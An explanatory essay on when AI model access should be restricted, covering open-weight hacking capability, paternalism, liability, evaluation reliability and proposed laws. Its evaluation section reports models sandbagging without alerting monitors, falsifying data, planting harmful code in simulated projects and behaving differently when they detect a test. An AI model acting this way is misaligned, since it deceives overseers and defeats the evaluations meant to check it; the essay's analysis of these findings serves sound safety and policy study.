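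The argument runs into trouble when every developer uses it. Imagine two models, each able to cause the full 150 in harm. Restricting both would prevent all of it, but restricting only one would prevent none, so each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk. Restricting both requires cooperation, which Trump adviser David Sacks doubted other countries would provide. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, he warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. He was right that American limits do not bind Moonshot, so how much those limits achieve depends on how far Moonshot is behind American developers.

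### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Kimi K3 still lagged behind Fable and GPT-5.6 at hacking, although CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with them overall. A week after the launch, NIST, the US standards agency, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The leading US models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

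The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

A criminal who can try again may be satisfied with a success rate of one in ten. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and the simulation did not penalize that. In July, restricting the best US models therefore still kept some valuable abilities from attackers, especially writing exploits for well-protected software like a browser.

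That advantage lasted about five months for Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model to trusted partners on June 9, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did.

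With so few attempts, those differences could easily be due to chance, so the results suggest a tie rather than a Chinese lead. But a model that only ties is still good enough for an attacker. Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, even without a jailbreak, and each successful attack cost about $42.

By then the best closed models were more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both got through AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could do. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since.

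Open-weight models trail closed models by somewhat less in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. General benchmarks are therefore likely to make an open-weight model look like a better substitute for a closed model in hacking than it is.

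Nobody has measured what share of attacks would move to another model, so the 80% is only an illustration. But the share is probably low when a closed model is clearly ahead and much higher once an open-weight model catches up. By December, keeping Mythos 5 from the public could do little to prevent attacks that Kimi K3.1 Pro could also carry out, though preventing misuse of GPT-6 Astra could still make a real difference. AISI's comparison covers only hacking, so it doesn't show whether open-weight models could replace closed ones in helping someone make a biological weapon.

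Open-weight developers have to make this judgement before release, because they cannot withdraw a model afterwards. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor it. Open weights also let a hospital keep its data on its own computers and rely on a model that the supplier can't change or discontinue. A closed developer can add a filter later if it has underestimated a danger, so an open-weight developer has more reason to be cautious when test results are uncertain.

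### Restrictions also affect defenders

Access limits also keep tools from defenders, as OpenAI objected in June. The company described GPT-5.6 Sol as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If this is right, limiting access to the model may hurt defenders more than attackers.

The user's calculation also leaves out benefits to other people. A programmer who repairs a widely used piece of software protects thousands of strangers. Suppose a restriction prevents 30 units of harm from attacks but shuts out defenders who would have prevented 40. The restriction then makes bystanders less safe, even before counting what the users lose.

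Supporters of restrictions reply that trusted partners get a head start. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best systems to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. Even OpenAI accepted a short limit on access, because it thought this was the best way to get to a wide release within weeks.

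This reply is convincing if the limit lasts only a few months and the organisations that maintain important software have access. It is less convincing for a hospital that has to wait for its suppliers' patches. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, the head start is over, and a defender still waiting for approval may have worse tools than a criminal. By December, this could have happened to a firm without access to Mythos 5, unless it used a newer filtered model or could run Kimi itself.

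### Risks that adults run themselves

Bad advice and emotional dependence are different because the person a restriction would protect is often the person who wants the model. Restricting that person's access for their own good, without their consent, is paternalism. Restricting the company instead can also be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which is still paternalistic if informed smokers accept the risk. A ban on offering companion chatbots to adults would be similar.

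Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he presumably does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, he should get a warning and then decide, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Mill made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

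The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows others to step in when a choice is not substantially voluntary, perhaps because the person is confused or misinformed. Hard paternalism also allows them to override an informed, voluntary choice. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind, as *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains.

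Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her medication because she believes that a doctor checks its answers. A soft paternalist would interrupt her to correct the mistake, but would let her continue if she then understood that no doctor was involved and still preferred the chatbot. A hard paternalist might block medical questions altogether, which would also affect people who use the answers sensibly or have no doctor to ask.

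Emotional dependence is harder to classify. Someone may know exactly what a companion chatbot is and still prefer it to other company, and other people's disapproval doesn't make that choice involuntary. But a lonely person who keeps trying to stop and can't may fit Mill's exception for absorption. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) questions where Feinberg draws the line but acknowledges that most arguments against paternalism need one. A pre-release evaluation can't determine which description fits a particular user, so a reminder to take a break or an easy way to set a time limit is better justified than withholding the model from every adult.

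Some stronger interventions can still respect people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that paternalism is justified if everyone, given suitable knowledge and motives, would agree to it in advance. Since anyone can become depressed, people might all accept a short intervention to prevent a suicide while others find out whether the person is ill. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could refuse to discuss suicide methods and direct the user to help, but that reasoning would not justify permanently banning the person from the model.

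Children are a separate case because a warning works only if the person reading it can weigh the risk. Mill excluded them from his harm principle and thought others must protect them from their own actions. Anyone who wants to restrict an adult's choice has to justify doing so, but with children, those who oppose the restriction have to justify their objection. An evaluation showing that a companion chatbot encourages dependence could therefore justify keeping it from children while only warning adults.

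Protecting children can still restrict adults. Age checks require adults to prove their age, and withholding a model from everyone would treat all users as children. Mill objected to limiting the number of beer houses for much the same reason. But he also extended his exception for children to whole societies that he considered immature, and used it to defend despotism. Because the exception is so easy to extend to adults, officials who claim that some group of adults cannot judge for itself should have to provide good evidence.

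### Making developers pay for harm

The law can also let a developer release a model but make the developer pay if someone gets hurt. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways of doing this. Under strict liability, those who cause an accident pay for the harm however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require.

In Shavell's model, a firm spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best amount for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A strictly liable firm pays both, so it chooses that amount without an official telling it to. A negligence rule produces the same level of care if the courts set the standard correctly, but courts need to know much more to set it.

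Under a negligence rule, however, firms do too much of the risky activity. Suppose each extra customer brings a developer 12 in revenue, good safeguards cost 5, and the remaining expected harm to bystanders is 10. If the safeguards meet the legal standard, the developer owes no damages and gains 7. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the harm and lose 3, so it would have a reason to limit access itself.

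Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, by making it much more expensive for them to insure against injury. They lose out if the gain in safety is worth less than the extra cost.

To decide between liability and regulation, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper that appeared in a law journal in 1984, considered four conditions. Liability looks better when:

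- the firms know more about the risk than the regulator does
- they can pay for all the harm they might cause
- their victims are likely to sue
- the courts cost less to run than a system of regulation

The case of the hospital patient given the wrong dose meets these conditions fairly well. The hospital and its supplier know how they use the model, can usually pay, and are easy to identify. Courts get involved only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator would have to review every use in advance. For harms like this, liability is probably better than an access limit, as long as the patient can find out that a model was involved.

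Liability is poorly suited to a major cyberattack or an engineered disease. The developer knows its model, but intelligence agencies may know more about who wants to misuse it. Victims may never learn which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $1 billion, so liability gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm.

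A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, giving each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But it would do little about a foreign developer the courts could not reach, and companies would still pay only after the damage was done. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that rules must come first, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

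Regulators make mistakes too, because they often lack information about the risk. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. If both applied, a developer that had passed a government test would still have to pay for harm that the testers missed, which would give it a reason to keep looking for problems after release.

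## Are evaluations accurate enough to decide who gets access?

Pre-release evaluations can be accurate enough to justify an access limit when wrongly releasing a model would do far more harm than wrongly blocking it. They are rarely accurate enough when the two mistakes would do about equal harm. They are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model fails to break into a browser, for example, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

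### Abilities that testers miss

Two tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the set-up. Irregular, an outside security lab, had Astra attempt 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them but never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave the model up to 64 subagents, helpers that work in parallel. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a copy of a browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The targets differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but anyone who saw only Irregular's results would probably have underestimated Astra.

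Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores were above OpenAI's threshold of 36%, but with a threshold of 55%, the result would have depended on whether OpenAI made that adjustment.

Outsiders who test a public model usually can't turn off its safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its filters blocked or diverted some of their prompts. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

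A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to try this, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag without being told to, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

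Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 10,000 runs, chance alone could hardly move Astra's rate outside the range of 0.1% to 0.3%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. More runs would not have shown what the model would do on a real task.

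Direct evidence shows that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. Removing thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

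Reading a model's reasoning reveals awareness of being tested only when the model puts it into words. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models. They tested whether a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could distinguish real conversations from test questions. It scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers gave no hint of awareness. The probe may have partly detected differences in style between real conversations and test questions.

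Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect of this awareness on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction between models. When AISI caught Astra planting harmful code in simulated software projects, the model had often considered that the environment might be fake and had sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the danger. When OpenAI published the card, AISI had not settled whether this was the case.

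Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step. Its monitor flagged 34 serious misbehaviours by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in about 10% of these cases, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had mentioned testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than Apollo's result, although the models could have recognised a test without mentioning it.

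A developer may have little it can honestly report if a model recognises that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had opportunities for blackmail and murder. The model had clearly recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

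### Short tests and shallow access

Working around evaluation awareness takes time, and outside evaluators rarely get much. In miclchen's list of published testing periods, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and its American counterpart had one week. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5, among the longest recent periods on the list, was shorter. The list leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so typical periods may be longer or shorter.

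A short testing period can leave an evaluator unable to formally assess a model, as happened to Apollo with Opus 4.6. Heidari and colleagues note that the model's output referred so often to being tested that Apollo thought its usual tests would give unreliable results. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on February 5 without one.

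With more time, evaluators would be more likely to find hidden abilities and less likely to raise false alarms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer periods allow evaluators to design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat surprising results.

Access to the model's internals matters for similar reasons. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, and measuring unspoken awareness requires access to the model's internal activity. An evaluator with black-box access can do neither. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Apollo recommends deeper access and would benefit from it, but these examples support its case.

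Charnock and colleagues suggest that the access evaluators need depends on how the result will be used. Black-box access may be enough for a minor update to an existing model, but they suggest white-box access and comprehensive information about the model when a deployment decision depends on the evaluation. By that standard, few of the outside tests in 2026 were thorough enough to be the sole basis for deciding who gets access.

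### What a score measures

A test can be accurate but have low measurement validity, which is the degree to which its result supports the conclusion people draw from it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example from self-driving cars. Companies testing in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in heavy traffic, even if its cars are worse. The counts are useful for monitoring each company, but they don't show whose cars are safer.

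Biological tests of AI models have the same weakness, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone start an epidemic. OpenAI uses harmless stand-ins, including one in which Astra had to predict how single mutations would change the activity of a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting one is difficult. The result is reassuring only if the ability to predict these effects is a good guide to the ability to design a dangerous virus, and if 0.60 is roughly where the danger begins.

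Tests can also leak information about their answers. In an older protein test, models had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. The test environment included a label containing "single_true", and some interim versions of the model inferred from this that only one candidate was correct. OpenAI has retired that test.

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. So the perfect score was probably too high, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was real.

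Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The best outside check on an access limit from that year is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at both finding and exploiting flaws. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw it already knows about, so they support only the claim about exploiting flaws.

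The evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 notable organisations had 262% more serious vulnerabilities on record than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more because they searched more. In curl, heavily checked software that AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploitation, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

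Some of the public argument about Mythos Preview came from people comparing different things. Several early benchmark results came from a weaker version of the model, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Other tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI's researchers could not tell from their tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. So the April limit was supported by good evidence about exploitation, but much less about how attacks would go in practice.

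### One success or every success

A model can be both dangerous and unreliable, because an attacker can keep trying until something works, while a hospital needs the model to be right every time. A single score may show only one of these problems.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. Their strictest score is the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four variants four times.

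If a model gets *c* of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With five right, the chance is 5/15, or 33%. A family's consistency score is the product of these chances for its four variants. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 tries right is therefore 96% accurate but scores 33% for consistency.

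The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Small differences between models on a single try became large on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that wants a model to read scanned forms has more reason to worry than one that wants it to sort text.

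The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and people answered just 91% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, so these figures are not error rates for everyday work. The gap between the two scores still matters to anyone planning to leave a model unsupervised.

ExploitBench gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes complete control of the target program. That is the right measure for judging danger, but a bank that wants to use the same model to repair its software should ask how often the model succeeds on all five attempts.

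### Results that go out of date

Testers may not see the version that customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own tests, which found that the fix worked.

A model's uses also change. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, and on September 29 it added an appendix about Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. A model that is safe enough when it answers questions may not be when it acts unattended for days. Scores can change too. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had set up the evaluations incorrectly. A hospital that relied on the card from the day it was published would have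 used the wrong figures for 19 days.

New evidence can change the judgement even if the model stays the same. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The change reflects greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during hacking evaluations, as the company had discussed in an August report.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when those no longer hold. Access limits should work the same way, since a limit based on outdated evidence is as hard to defend as an outdated safety rating.

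### From a test result to a decision

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 45 of the dangerous models and 95 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 45 in 140 chance of being dangerous, or about 32%. It clears 5 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 5 in 860 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.6%.

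Most flagged models are therefore safe, even though the test is right 90% of the time. Whether to block them anyway depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *F* be the harm from wrongly blocking a safe model and *M* the harm from wrongly releasing a dangerous one. If a flagged model has probability *p* of being dangerous, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from blocking it and *pM* from releasing it. Blocking is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

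| Cost of a wrong release (*M*) | Block if the chance of danger exceeds | Flagged model (32%) | Cleared model (0.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *F* | 50% | Release | Release |
| 10 times *F* | 9% | Block | Release |
| 200 times *F* | 0.5% | Block | Block |

With this test, the result affects the decision only if *M* is between about 2 and 171 times *F*. Below that range, even a flagged model is worth releasing. Above it, even a cleared model is too risky to release, so the developer needs a better test or stronger safeguards.

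*M* should count only the model's marginal risk, so it may be small however alarming the test result is.

The other figures are also uncertain. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a flagged model has an 8% chance of being dangerous, just under the 9% threshold in the second row. If models recognise the test, so that it catches only half of the dangerous ones, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 0.6% to 2.8%. Evaluators can't measure a test's sensitivity directly because they don't have a collection of models that really are dangerous.

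Specificity can be much higher for a narrow question. A working exploit leaves little doubt that a model can write that exploit. If a test wrongly flagged only 1% of safe models, a flagged model would have an 83% chance of being dangerous. That would justify blocking it even if blocking a safe model were as bad as allowing access to a dangerous one. But being able to write an exploit is only part of what makes a model dangerous, since the safeguards may hold or attackers may have little use for the exploit.

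A developer can also delay a flagged model briefly and test it again. If a second test of the same quality makes its mistakes independently of the first, a model that fails both has an 81% chance of being dangerous. Say that *M* equals *F* and that the delay costs a twentieth of *F* for each safe model. Releasing all 140 flagged models would cost 45*F*. Delaying them and then following the second test would cost about 19*F*:

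- 4.75*F* from delaying the 95 safe models
- 9.5*F* from blocking the safe models that the second test also flags
- 4.5*F* from releasing the dangerous models that the second test clears

A short delay can therefore be worthwhile even when a lasting block is not. The calculation fails if both tests have the same weakness. A model that recognises one simulated company as a simulation will probably recognise another, so the second test should use a different method, such as replaying real tasks or examining the model's internal activity.

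### Can weak tests still inform people?

People who oppose access limits often say that tests too weak to justify a restriction are still good enough to inform users. The calculation partly supports them. An access limit applies one threshold to everyone, but people who know that a model has a 32% chance of being dangerous can set their own. A hobbyist with little to lose may go ahead while a hospital waits. A law firm can try the model on old cases before trusting it with new ones, and it can reverse its decision without asking anyone. People affected by a mistaken access limit have a harder time correcting it.

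However, this argument works only if people get the probability and the reasons for doubting it, and a simple grade omits both. Imagine a hospital for which wrongly using a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a safe one. It should accept a model only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 2%. It should therefore accept a model that passed a test with 90% sensitivity, which leaves a 0.6% chance of danger, but reject one that passed a test with 50% sensitivity, which leaves a 2.8% chance. If both models are simply graded "passed", the hospital cannot tell them apart.

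Missing details cause the same problem with ordinary scores. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind one of its hallucination results, not even the number of test items. Scores from small tests are less precise. A model that gets 29 of 30 questions right scores 97%, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 83% to 99%. With the same score on 3,000 questions, the range would be 96% to 98%.

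Some results are too weak either to decide who gets access or to inform those who choose. A test that flags half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones leaves the chance of danger at 5% whatever the result, so publishing the result informs nobody. Apollo's low rates of misbehaviour for Astra may be almost as uninformative. They would be misleading as a safety grade, because a firm might rely on them to give the model more freedom.

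A faulty published grade can also lead thousands of firms to make the same error at the same time, much as a mistaken access limit would. Each firm can still correct the error for itself, but only if it has a way to discover it.

### Stating the uncertainty

Whoever decides access needs an estimate of the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, preferably as a range. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The warning is useful, but it could mean a 5% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong block, a 5% chance favors releasing the model and a 40% chance favors blocking it.

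The decision-maker also needs to know how hard the testers tried. A report should give the hours and tools they used, whether they had switched off refusals, and how often the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. It should also name the version tested and the changes that would require a new test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an outside evaluator's finding depends on trusting the developer. The first matches the best current practice. The second requires access to more private information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and the top two are not yet feasible. Reporting the level would help readers see when two "low risk" findings deserve different amounts of confidence.

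Deployers need to know how many attempts each failure rate is based on and how consistent the results were. Lin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a comparison is meant to show and under which conditions it holds. For example, a hospital choosing a model to read referral letters might test models on several hundred real letters, including handwritten ones, and count how many each model reads correctly on every attempt. An accuracy figure of 97% alone would not be enough to decide whether a nurse should check each letter.

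A developer might warn users in a notice that the model miscounted objects in about one in ten photos during testing, so they should check any count that matters. If the developer has no good estimate of the error rate, it should say so instead of offering a reassuring label.

### The cost of waiting for better tests

Those who favour access limits reply that refusing to act on an imperfect test is also a decision. In the example where a wrong release causes ten times the loss of a wrong block, releasing all 1,000 models would result in a loss of 500*F, compared with 145*F from following the test. Waiting for reliable tests before restricting access would therefore more than triple the loss.

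The same reasoning can count against limiting access. If the two mistakes cause equal losses, following the test leads to a loss of 100*F*, while releasing everything leads to a loss of only 50*F*. Blocking every model until a perfect test exists would lead to a loss of 950*F* in both cases. Poor tests therefore don't make either release or blocking the safe default.

When testers cannot reach a conclusion, the estimated chance that a model is dangerous should stay the same. If that chance was 5%, blocking the model makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model would do more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6 should therefore not have changed Anthropic's confidence in the model. In practice, a missing assessment can easily have the same effect as a pass, because the release date arrives whether or not the evaluators have finished.

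## Who should have the power to restrict a model, and under what rules?

An official should be able to block a dangerous AI model within hours, but should then have to defend the block before an independent judge within a few weeks. None of the main laws and bills under discussion in December 2026 provides for both. The leading U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department act at once, but could keep the developer out of court for 45 days. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the department to win in court before blocking a model.

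| Who decides | What triggers a restriction | Who has to prove the case | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under its own safety framework | Its own threshold and judgement | Nobody outside the company | None | None for customers it excludes |
| US agency using existing powers, as in June 2026 | Officials' judgement, with no published standard | Officials published no evidence | None | None designed for AI models |
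| European Commission, under the AI Act | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate | The Commission, which must give reasons | None | EU courts |
| Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The department, before its own hearing officer | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Federal court, after a final order |
| Licensed private verifier, under the FRONTIER Act | It cannot restrict a model, only refer an imminent risk to the department | The department, if it acts on the referral | 72 hours to refer | As for the department's orders |
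| Federal court, under Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic harm | The department, before the judge | No block until the court rules | Higher courts |

### Disclosure laws and developers' own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains which abilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they do when a model has one. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for an incident report.

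Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official block a model. New York's legislature voted to bar developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Both states rely on fines, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, but developers can write vague frameworks that are easy to obey.

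These laws therefore leave the decision to the developer, which knows its model best and can act immediately, as Anthropic did in April with Claude Mythos Preview. But developers' own frameworks only loosely constrain them, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra showed. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

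Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks developers can raise one another's standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few of these conversations, the other companies take much more interest in the practice. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. Pressure from recruits may work on a company that competes for safety-minded researchers, but it doesn't protect the public from one that doesn't compete for them.

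The European Union's AI Act also starts from disclosure, but has stronger enforcement powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to hold back or withdraw a model that exceeds it.

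Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally gets a chance to respond first and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model could be on sale for months before the Commission finished investigating.

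### Private verifiers with public licences

The main US proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn the existing minimum standard for state laws into a maximum.

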